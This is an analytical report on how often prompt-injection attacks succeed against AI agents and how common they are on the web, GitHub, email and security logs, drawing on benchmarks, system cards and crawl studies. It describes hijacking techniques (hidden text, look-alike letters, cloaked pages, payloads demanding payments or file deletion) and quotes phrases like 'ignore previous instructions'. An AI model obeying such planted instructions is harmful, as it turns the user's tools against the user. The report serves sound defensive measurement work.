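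Even when a test covers every type of attack, the real attacks of each type may be stronger or weaker than the ones in the test. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model. Selecting these attacks raised success rates about fivefold, from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, were the strongest, and succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

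### Results from 2026

The competition has continued, with rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August listed in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, uses a benchmark from the first-quarter round, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across models. Without added safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Anthropic reports its best result so far on this benchmark for a later model, Mythos 5.1.

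Anthropic also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and measured attack success rates of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15. It accessed other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, so the comparison is not exact. It says its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable because contestants had tried attacks on that model while developing them.

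In Anthropic's other tests, the attacker could refine attacks against the test scenarios. The coding and computer use tests used Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, and the browsing tests used attacks by professional testers. The results below are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting.

| Surface | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
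|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 scenarios |

The coding and computer use tests used probes as safeguards, which inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The browser test used Anthropic's strongest setting, auto mode, which adds a second check that blocks dangerous tool calls.

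It is unclear which browser figure an analyst should use for $s$. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, where probes are always on, so no Cowork user has the unprotected agent that was hijacked in 3.70% of attempts. The 0% figure applies only to users who turn on auto mode. Anthropic gives no figure for probes without auto mode, but the success rate is presumably between 0% and 3.70%.

A model's resistance to attack also varies from test to test. On the competition benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.6% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. The order reversed in the browser test without safeguards, where 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Extended thinking also had opposite effects on Opus 4.8, reducing the attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raising it from 17.8% to 31.5%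 in the browser.

An attack's success rate can depend as much on the operator's instructions as on the model. Reflection AI tested its own model, Beam, and ten others with one fixed message written to look as if it came from the user. It then added a short paragraph to the standing instructions, telling the agent to treat tool results as data and ignore instructions in them. On one of the two test sets, the attack's success rate fell from 3.1% to 0.3% against Beam and from 43.4% to 1.1% against another model, Inkling 1T. Two deployments of the same model could therefore differ about fortyfold in how often a common attack works. These results cover only attackers who do not adapt, and an attacker who knew about the paragraph might find a way around it.

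### One attempt or many

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 2025 results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. Attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time when they had 10 attempts and 63% of the time when they had 100.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts would be $1 - (1 - 0.047)^K$, which is 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are harder than others. Extra attempts add little on an easy scenario, because an earlier attempt has probably already succeeded, and they rarely help on a very hard one.

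A simple model in which 63% of scenarios can be broken, with a 7.5% chance per attempt, and the other 37% cannot be broken at all fits these numbers well. Its single-attempt rate is 63% × 7.5%, or 4.7%, and its rate for 100 attempts is almost exactly 63%. For 10 attempts it predicts 34.0%, close to the 33.6% that Gray Swan measured. Other patterns of variation would probably fit too, and the 37% may only be very hard to break. Still, the agent seems to have been safe from this set of attacks in a good share of scenarios and quite vulnerable in the rest.

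Successes cluster even more strongly in the results for Opus 5 without safeguards. If each browser attempt had the same independent 3.70% chance of success, 10 attempts per scenario would have broken about 41 of the 129 scenarios, but the attacks broke 11. The 3.70% rate corresponds to about 48 successes, all in those 11 scenarios, so attempts there worked roughly 43% of the time. For computer use, Shade would have broken about 9 of the 14 scenarios if every attempt had an equal and independent chance, but it broke one.

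The right rate for the formula depends on how the attacker delivers the attack. Someone who plants a web page usually gets one attempt per agent, because the agent reads the page and moves on. The attacker may never learn that the attack failed and cannot rewrite it for that visit. Multiplying encounters by the single-attempt rate is then correct, and using the 63% would overstate compromises about thirteenfold. An attacker who sends emails can try again, but $N \times d$ already counts each message as a new encounter. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also make detection more likely.

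However, an attacker who gets only one attempt in deployment may have made hundreds beforehand on a private copy of the agent. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, estimates the cost of this preparation. Successful attacks took an average of 109 queries to the model and $5.92 before the training, and 227 queries and $34.90 after it. The training also cut success rates by about a factor of ten, but $34.90 is a small expense for an attacker who can reuse the result on thousands of agents.

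A rehearsed attack is far more likely to work than an average one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. For Opus 4.5, $s$ could therefore range from 0.5% for a typical contest attempt to more than 50% for an attack that someone had already perfected against it. Real attackers' success rate is probably well below the higher figure, because they don't know the deployment's instructions, its tools or what the user will ask. How far below depends on how many of them rehearse, which we can't learn from a success rate alone.

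### Near-duplicate attacks

The attacks in a test may number in the thousands but rely on only a few ideas. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's, and tested both copies with three new attacks.

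The copy that had trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four setups the researchers tried. In its worst result, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The researchers think this is at least partly because the tools keep reusing a trick once it works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, so changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text can count as a new attack. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked.

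People also copy attacks. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studies players who attack each other with prompt injections and sometimes reuse an attack they have received. The text was identical in 64% of these reuses and differed only in letter case or spacing in the rest. The Gray Swan organisers removed duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the text, which catches identical copies but would miss those with different letter case or spacing.

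Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of clustering, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to AI safety tests. If $n$ trials fall into groups of average size $m$, and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of trials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection of 7,132 attacks was divided equally among 50 tricks and that results within each trick had a correlation of 0.5. Testing an agent on all 7,132 would give about as much information as 99 independent trials.

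Reflection AI's test is an extreme case. On one of the two test sets, each model faced 949 attacks, all made from the same template. The test shows fairly precisely how one attack performs across many tasks, but gives little information about any other attack.

### What zero successes can establish

In the browser test with auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If a share $p$ of all such scenarios could be broken, the chance of seeing no successes in 129 independent ones would be $(1-p)^{129}$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 2.3%, so with 95% confidence the true share is no higher than that. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit.

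Results cluster by scenario, so the 10 attempts at each one are not independent. Without safeguards, about 48 successes came from just 11 scenarios, so when one attempt at a scenario fails, the next is likely to fail too. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would therefore set the limit too low, at 0.23%. The true limit on the rate per attempt probably lies between 0.23% and 2.3%, and the higher number is safer to use. At that limit, a million encounters with similar attacks could still lead to 23,000 compromises.

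Kaur is stricter about attackers who adapt. If an expert makes a hundred attempts and bases each on the results of the last, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed. By this standard, Shade's 8,000 attempts in the coding test amount to at most 40 trials.

To measure how much a clean result should change our minds, Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the success rate is $p$ and that it is some fraction of $p$, such as half. If it is half, a clean result in $n$ independent trials multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

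$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1 - p}{1 - p/2}\right)^{n}$$

For 129 scenarios and a $p$ of 1%, this is 0.52. Someone who thought that rates of 1% and 0.5% were equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one. For a $p$ of 0.1% it is 0.94, which hardly changes anything, although the choice between 0.1% and 0.05% would double or halve an estimate of compromises. Kaur calculates how many independent trials, all clean, it takes to shift the odds by a given factor:

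| Shift in the odds | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur uses these numbers to argue against dismissing safety tests altogether. A few hundred trials without a successful attack are good evidence against a success rate of 1%, but they are almost useless for telling a rate of one in ten thousand from one in twenty thousand. That would take either an enormous test or a more discriminating one.

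A discriminating test is one that a weak agent would probably fail and a strong agent would probably pass. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign of this kind provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean trials at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 90% of safe models, its failure would provide no evidence that a model is safe. Testers can partly check whether a test is discriminating by running the same attacks on a system they know to be weak. The browser attacks succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so the test can detect a vulnerable agent.

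A low attack success rate can also come from an agent that does very little. Reflection AI warns about this for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which fell for 4.6% of attacks on one test set but completed only 21.7% of the ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it.

These calculations apply only to attacks like those in the test. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test to deployment, a clean result sets no limit on the rate in deployment. An agent might fail against only one kind of attack, and that kind could be almost absent from the test but make up nearly all real attacks. To see how well public tests represent real use, Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

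But that comparison is with ordinary use, and a good security test should look different from ordinary use. The relevant comparison is with real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Building one would probably improve estimates of $s$ more than enlarging the existing tests.

### Forecasting rare successes

A test in which no attack succeeds doesn't distinguish an attack that would work once in a thousand tries from one that would never work. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures too rare to show up in testing by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can measure this by running the query many times or, for a specific output, by reading the probability directly from the model.

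Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method extrapolates from those. It converts each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$ is close to a straight line when $\psi$ is large. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then

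$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\psi_n + b$$

Jones and colleagues estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$.

Suppose that one attack in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of working and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. On the line through these two points, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log p$ by two thirds. This gives a forecast that one attack in 10,000 has at least a 4.6% chance of working and one in 100,000 has at least a 13% chance. A test that ran 1,000 of these attacks once each could easily record no successes or only one or two.

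They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using queries written by another model. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. Their forecasts of the chance that at least one of many queries would succeed were off by a factor of about 20 on average with a sample of 1,000. Each line is fitted to ten points, so an unlucky sample can change the forecast a lot.

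That accuracy is useful for quantities that are uncertain by several powers of ten, but it depends on the test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could build suitable tests from past usage or a small trial release. This approach is reasonable for accidents, where users don't care whether their query triggers a failure. They did not study adaptive attackers, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model.

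Attackers who rehearse break the assumption because they use only their most successful attacks. In the example above, 99% of attacks work less than 0.1% of the time, but someone who tried 100,000 of them privately and planted only the best would probably succeed in at least a tenth of encounters. Anyone who copied that attack would do about as well. A developer could still use the forecast to estimate how good the best of many attacks would be, if attackers write theirs the way the test attacks were written. To estimate the average success rate in deployment, it would be better to test agents on injections that researchers have collected from real web pages, since these at least reflect what attackers chose to publish.

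## Attack frequency on the public web

Researchers can use injections collected from real web pages to measure how well attacks work, and if they also record how many pages they searched, they can calculate the attack density $d$. The web is the easiest channel for this because Common Crawl, a public archive, offers copies of billions of pages for download, so researchers don't need access to a company's logs.

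### Counting injections in a crawl

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. They collected phrases that earlier papers, security blogs and public demonstrations associate with prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", then swapped in alternative verbs, targets and identities to get 3,963 phrases. They used plain text matching because running a language model over every page would have cost too much.

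The search produced 27,860 matches, and more than half were false alarms. Tutorials, news articles and code samples about prompt injection contain the same phrases as the attacks. Khodayari and colleagues grouped similar matches, inspected them, and kept those that functioned as instructions to an AI system. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. They accepted every match in an HTTP header without this check. A server sends headers along with a page, but browsers do not display them, so such a phrase is unlikely to be there by accident.

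The two densities are

$$d_{\text{page}} = \frac{9{,}676}{1.2 \text{ billion}} \approx 8.1 \text{ per million}, \qquad d_{\text{host}} = \frac{285}{24.8 \text{ million}} \approx 11.5 \text{ per million}$$

The formula for expected compromises should use page density, because $N$ counts the pages an agent reads. Host density is closer to a count of decisions to place an injection. Site operators placed about 81% of the injections, and one operator can add the same line to thousands of pages by editing a template or a server setting. Affected hosts had 34 affected pages on average.

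Injected pages cluster by host, so an agent's chance of encountering one depends on how it selects pages. An agent that reads 10,000 pages picked at random from the crawl should encounter 0.08 injected pages on average, and has a 7.7% chance of encountering at least one. If it instead reads every crawled page on 200 randomly chosen hosts, also about 10,000 pages, the expected number is still about 0.08. But the chance of encountering any is only 0.23%, because the injected pages would nearly all come from one site.

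Host density can also be misleading, because it would count a job board with hundreds of independent authors as a single case. The crawl contained 2,058 injected pages on only 25 job board and marketplace hosts, and many different people probably wrote them.

Clustering also makes the page density less certain than a count of 9,676 suggests. Five of the ten most common templates appear on up to 3,368 pages but on no more than six hosts. If a few of those sites had removed the text before the crawl, the measured density could have been noticeably lower.

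### What the injections ask for

Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected servers, and found another 3,312 injections. Because they searched for the phrases directly, they have no count of clean pages. The combined set of 15,387 injections is therefore useful for describing what people write, but not for calculating a density.

The density of each category of detected injections is at most its page count divided by 1.2 billion, the value it would have if every page in the category had come from Common Crawl.

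| Purpose | Injections | Pages | Hosts | Highest possible density, per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption, mostly demands for nonsense output | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 | 6.1 |
| – of which command injection | 157 | 141 | 24 | 0.12 |
| Content and data protection | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 | 2.8 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 | 2.0 |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 | 1.2 |
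| Promotion and reputation | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 | 1.0 |
| Data exfiltration | 13 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |

An injection can have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than 15,387. In a typical overlap, a site owner objects to AI training and tells any model reading the page to return random numbers. Under the definitions used here, that instruction is an attack, but a plain request not to copy the page is not.

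Command injections are meant to make the agent do something destructive, such as delete files or a database. Command injections and attempts to extract secrets or system prompts together appear on at most 151 pages, or about one page in eight million. Disruption of any kind is nearly fifty times as common. An analyst therefore cannot pair the overall density of 8.1 per million pages with a success rate from tests of data theft.

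The density also depends on what an agent's browsing tool passes to the model. Of the 12,075 injections in Common Crawl, 5,408 were in headers that the site operator had set. An agent that receives only the page would not read these, which leaves about 5.6 injections per million pages. Agents that work from screenshots would encounter even fewer. In the combined set, Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that a person would see the text in only 236 cases, on 222 pages, which suggests a density of perhaps 0.2 per million pages for these agents.

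### Age and location

To find out how long the injections last, Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93.1% already contained an injection. The share was 77.3% at six months and 65.8% at twelve. At least 59% of all the affected pages therefore contained an injection a year before the crawl.

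These percentages cover only pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so they exclude any injections removed before then. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in visible or hidden page elements were gone, for example because job listings had expired or forms had changed. Some sites may also have been hiding the text from automated browsers.

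A crawl measures prevalence, so it catches long-lived text more often than short-lived text. If a crawler visits each page once a month, an injection that stays up for a week has about a one in four chance of appearing in that month's snapshot. This does not bias $d$, because an agent also reads each page at one moment and is just as likely to miss the injection. But a crawl does undercount the people who run short campaigns.

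Injections are rarest on the 10,000 most popular domains, and the rate rises sharply beyond rank 100,000. Some highly ranked job listing, web hosting and shopping sites also have elevated rates. A crawl counts every page equally, but agents presumably spend more of their time on popular sites, so 8.1 per million is probably too high for the pages a typical agent reads. Correcting the estimate requires weighting pages by how often agents visit them.

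### How often the injections work

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey the prompts the team had found. They chose one page at random for each distinct prompt and drew 100 of these pages. Thirteen models then summarised each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs.

| Form in which the model received the page | Followed the injection | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
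| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed the injection in about 1.6% of all runs. The rate was highest, at 8.0%, for small models (up to 8 billion parameters) reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that marks a passage as hidden, so an injected instruction looks like part of the article. The rates for HTML and raw responses were low partly because some pages were too long for the model, which is poor protection. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

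These trials use text that people published on the web, which is an advantage over contests and automated attackers. However, the published success rates can't be used directly as $s$ in the formula, because they are shares of all runs. These include runs where the model failed on a long page, and any where it never received the part of the response containing the injection. A header, for example, reaches the model only in the raw response. The success rate per encounter is therefore higher than the published rate, though it is hard to tell by how much.

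The results are also not weighted by how common each prompt is. The most common template, which asks for random numbers, accounts for 23% of the injections in the combined set, but identical copies count only once in the sample. Suppose this template supplied only one or two of the 100 prompts and worked 10% of the time, while all the others worked 1% of the time. The measured rate would be close to 1%, but the average over all injections would be about 3%. If the common template never worked, the measured rate would instead be too high.

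Finally, the models only wrote summaries and had no tools. This is a reasonable test of demands to produce nonsense or praise a product, but not of demands to delete a file or send an email. Khodayari and colleagues expect that full agents could be more or less susceptible. Agents might be more vulnerable because they take more steps, or less vulnerable because developers add confirmations and filters.

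### Google's repeated scans

Google also searched Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages, and published its results in 2026. It searched for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place in the document, and had people review the remaining matches. The method resembles that of Khodayari and colleagues, with a language model doing much of the sorting.

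Google found similar kinds of text: pranks, attempts to promote businesses, notes to guide AI summaries, and attempts to drive AI systems away. One site directed AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and a few commands to delete the user's files, but most seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. It did not see significant use of the advanced data theft techniques that researchers published in 2025.

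Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that rate continued, malicious injections would roughly triple in a year. But Google gives neither the number of cases nor a density, and if the counts were small, such as a rise from 25 cases to 33, the increase could easily be chance. Snapshots also differ in size, so if Google compared raw counts, some of the increase might come from a larger crawl. The 32% is some evidence of growth, but a weak basis for projecting the October 2025 density to a later date.

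### Cases from security companies

Three security companies have published examples of malicious pages. The examples show that certain kinds of attack exist, but none of the companies reported how many pages it searched.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' research group, describes the most elaborate example. A page with a scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Some used zero-size text or letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. Others repeated the instruction in several languages or used a script to assemble it after the page had loaded. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad-checking system.

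Data destruction accounts for 14.2% of the attacker intents in Unit 42's data, whereas command injections make up only 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' combined set. The categories differ somewhat, but how each group found its pages probably explains more of the gap. A security company's monitoring tends to pick up pages that are already suspicious, so its percentages describe the attacks it detects rather than attacks across the web.

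Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for phrases such as "If you are an LLM". One page contains an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contains a request to credit the author and use the word "cows" repeatedly. Sewani writes that in every case an agent reads the page and a real-world action follows, but the evidence is the text on the pages, and the post documents no agent that obeyed. Sewani also takes templates shared between sites as a sign of organised tooling, though they could equally be jokes that people copied from each other.

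Adding up such reports would count some pages twice. The PayPal site appears in both Unit 42's list and Forcepoint's. A line telling AI systems to print "cabbage" five million times appears in both Unit 42's report and the examples from Khodayari and colleagues.

The two campaigns Zscaler described, which sought cryptocurrency payments, are more clearly criminal. One imitated the documentation of a nonexistent Python library to reach coding assistants (Paganini, 2026, *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*). The other impersonated a cryptocurrency tracking service. According to SC Media, Zscaler linked the first campaign to a single GitHub account with ten repositories for similar sites. Ten malicious sites may therefore be the work of one attacker.

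Mascellino reports that both campaigns also manipulated search engines to rank their pages highly. Two sites among billions of pages hardly change the density $d$, but an agent that searches for the right term might open one of them first. An average over the whole crawl therefore understates how often agents encounter pages promoted this way.

### A later scan of GitHub

The largest later scan covers GitHub, where people publish and discuss code. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), proposed code changes and comments, mostly from June to September 2026. They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives, rather than searching for phrases. Language models filtered the results, and people reviewed every item that remained.

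They found 2,281 pieces of hidden text aimed at AI systems, or 16 per million items. Two thirds of these came from projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43, or about one in 3.3 million items, were attacks, which they define as text that tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. One account posted 11 of the 43 on a single day, and without those the rate would be one in 4.5 million.

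Nakibly and Babo compare their rate of 16 per million on GitHub with roughly 13 per million on the web. They got the web figure by dividing all the injections Khodayari and colleagues found by the 1.2 billion URLs in Common Crawl, but more than a fifth of those injections came from Censys and Shodan. Without them, the correct figure is 10 injections per million URLs. The GitHub and web rates also aren't directly comparable, because most of the text counted on GitHub would not count as an injection on the web. It might be fairer to compare GitHub's 0.3 attacks per million items with the web's rate of at most about 0.13 pages per million containing command injections or exfiltration attempts. Serious attempts seem to be very rare in both places.

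In the GitHub data, the rate of hidden text directed at AI more than doubled between June and September 2026, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and proposed changes. The number of attacks did not rise, with monthly counts of 15, 5, 8 and 4. A scan that did not separate attacks from other uses of hidden text would have shown rapid growth in "prompt injection".

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks to five recent models with simulated tools, giving each model one try per attack. One small, fast model carried out 8 (19%), and the other four carried out none. Zero successes in 43 independent trials would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%, but the 11 posts from one account are not independent.

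### Which way the blind spots push

Khodayari and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, because a search for known phrases misses text in other languages, encoded text, text inside images, and requests worded like ordinary business. For example, one of the GitHub attacks was a feature request for a game bot that asked the coding agent to include a secret bonus for the requester, and it contained none of the usual phrases. The search probably undercounts serious attacks more than jokes, since pranksters have little reason to evade detection.

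Reviewing the matches by hand limits false positives. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub data for 3,721 phrases, and 116 of the 123 candidates left after initial filtering were false alarms. When they used a language model as a classifier, people confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items it labelled as attacks. Scans that skip human review could therefore overstate the density of attacks many times over.

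Some sites may show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents. Common Crawl's crawler would receive the clean version, and so would a researcher who checked the page in a browser. A search of stored HTML can also miss injections that scripts assemble after the page loads. Both kinds of page again make the estimate too low. Nobody has measured how common they are, and the attackers most able to build them are presumably also the most dangerous.

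Common Crawl also skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling. Owners who disallow crawling are probably more likely than others to plant text against AI systems, so excluding their sites lowers the measured density of this fairly harmless kind of attack.

It is less clear whether injections are more or less common on sites behind a login. Large platforms moderate what people post, but they also let anyone write to a big audience. Google has reserved social media for a separate study. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) classified 10% of 137,014 items on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as injections, about ten thousand times the density on the open web. However, Moltbook is unusual, one prolific account had a large effect on the results, and automatic classification may have inflated them. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found hidden injections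 in about 1% of résumés, whose writers know that an AI system may read them and have something to gain. At that rate, an agent screening a hundred résumés would encounter about as many injections as a browsing agent would in roughly 120,000 pages.

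## Attack frequency in security logs, decoy systems and add-on marketplaces

Public crawls miss much of what agents read, including email, internal documents and user-installed add-ons. Security companies and researchers publish counts for some of these channels, but they count different things, such as flagged prompts, quarantined messages, connections to a decoy or listings in a marketplace. Few of these counts can be used directly as the attack density $d$ in the formula.

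### Flagged prompts

The security company Check Point sells software that inspects the text going into its customers' AI systems. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to close to 1% of everything the company observed in May. Detections of short malicious prompts stayed about level. Long prompts are more likely to contain web pages, documents and tool output, so Check Point sees the rise as a sign that indirect prompt injection is becoming an operational threat.

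If 1% of prompts carried an attack, attacks would be roughly a thousand times as common as the injected pages that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web (8.1 per million). But Check Point doesn't make clear which prompts the 1% refers to. Check Point Research's July summary describes it as a share of "observed prompts", but the chart in the full report plots separate rates for short and long prompts, which suggests that the 1% is a share of long prompts only. If a tenth of all prompts were long, 1% of the long ones would be 0.1% of all prompts.

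The chart also shows a median but doesn't specify whether it is taken across customers, days or something else. Suppose three customers send the same number of prompts, and the software flags 0.1%, 1% and 10% of them respectively. The median rate is 1%, but the software flags 3.7% of all the prompts, which is the rate one would use to estimate total compromises.

Check Point doesn't report the number of prompts behind the figure, describe the customers or give error rates for its classifier, the program that decides which prompts to flag. The rise could therefore reflect thousands of detections or a few dozen, and a few new customers could have caused it, for example a company that attacks its own system as a test.

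The flags probably also mix planted text with direct attacks. When Check Point reviewed attacks from late 2025, the most common goal was to extract the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Anyone can attempt this by typing into a chatbot. The logs also omit attacks that the classifier doesn't detect and all attacks at companies without the product.

Check Point also reports that the share of "high-risk" prompts, in which employees share sensitive data with an outside AI service, doubled from 2% to 4% in a year. This share is not an attack rate, because employees can share such data without an attacker being involved.

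### Correcting for classifier error

Even with a clear denominator, the share of prompts that a classifier flags is not the share that carry attacks. Let $p$ be the flagged share and $\pi$ the true share. The classifier's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of attacks that it flags, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of harmless prompts that it leaves alone. The earlier equation for a judge that makes mistakes applies here too, with $p$ as the measured rate, $\pi$ as the true rate, $Se$ as TPR and $1 - Sp$ as FPR. Solving it for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests:

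$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose the classifier flags 1% of prompts and has a sensitivity of 80%. The answer depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | True share of prompts with attacks |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.13% |
| 99.8% | 1.00% |
| 99.5% | 0.63% |
| 99.0% | 0% |

With a specificity of 99%, false alarms would account for every flag, so the data would be consistent with no attacks. Sensitivity matters less. At a specificity of 99.5%, lowering the sensitivity from 95% to 50% only raises the estimated true share from 0.53% to 1.01%. If the formula gives a negative number, either the assumed specificity is too low or the result is due to chance.

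Check Point's classifier flagged 1% in May, five times the share in March, so the March share was about 0.2%. Even if every flag in March was a false alarm, the classifier's specificity that month would still have been about 99.8%. If it was no lower in May, at least four fifths of the May flags were correct.

But the specificity may have fallen. Check Point notes that prompts grew as agents took in larger blocks of outside content, and longer text offers more chances for a false alarm. If a classifier checked prompts passage by passage and wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless passages, it would flag about 0.2% of harmless prompts with four passages and 1% of those with twenty. A fivefold increase in length would then produce the whole rise without any attacks. Long prompts probably didn't grow that much in two months, but a smaller increase could explain part of the rise.

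Small error rates matter most when attacks are rare. *MalSkills* (2026) applied a detector to about 150,000 agent skills. The detector flagged 620, and two reviewers confirmed 400 of those as malicious. If the other 220 were false alarms, the detector's specificity was about 99.85%, yet more than a third of its flags were wrong.

Vendors could avoid most of this uncertainty by having people review random samples of flagged and unflagged prompts. The flagged sample would show what share of flags are correct, and the unflagged sample would show how many attacks the classifier misses. Publishing these two numbers wouldn't reveal anything about individual customers.

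### Email

Microsoft's Defender software caught almost 10,000 prompt injection attempts by email in four weeks, Touil reported in November (*Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks*, 2026). The count covers only some of Microsoft's customers. Microsoft switched the detection feature on in early July for organisations with its Plan 2 or E5 subscriptions, and the feature automatically quarantines messages it detects with high confidence (Microsoft, 2026).

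The count comes without a total number of emails. For a rough sense of scale, Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports about 7.6 billion phishing emails detected from April to June, or 2.3 billion per four weeks. This implies roughly one detected injection for every 230,000 phishing emails. The true ratio of injections to phishing emails is probably higher, because the phishing count presumably covers more customers. The two counts also come from different months. Still, prompt injection seems to be a tiny part of malicious email so far.

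A quarantined email normally causes no encounter, because the agent never reads it. To estimate $d$ for email, we would need the number of injections that got through. If Defender catches 90% of injections, 10,000 detections imply about 1,100 delivered messages, and if it catches half, they imply 10,000. Unless we know Defender's sensitivity, we can infer little from the number of attacks it blocks about how many Microsoft's customers' agents encounter.

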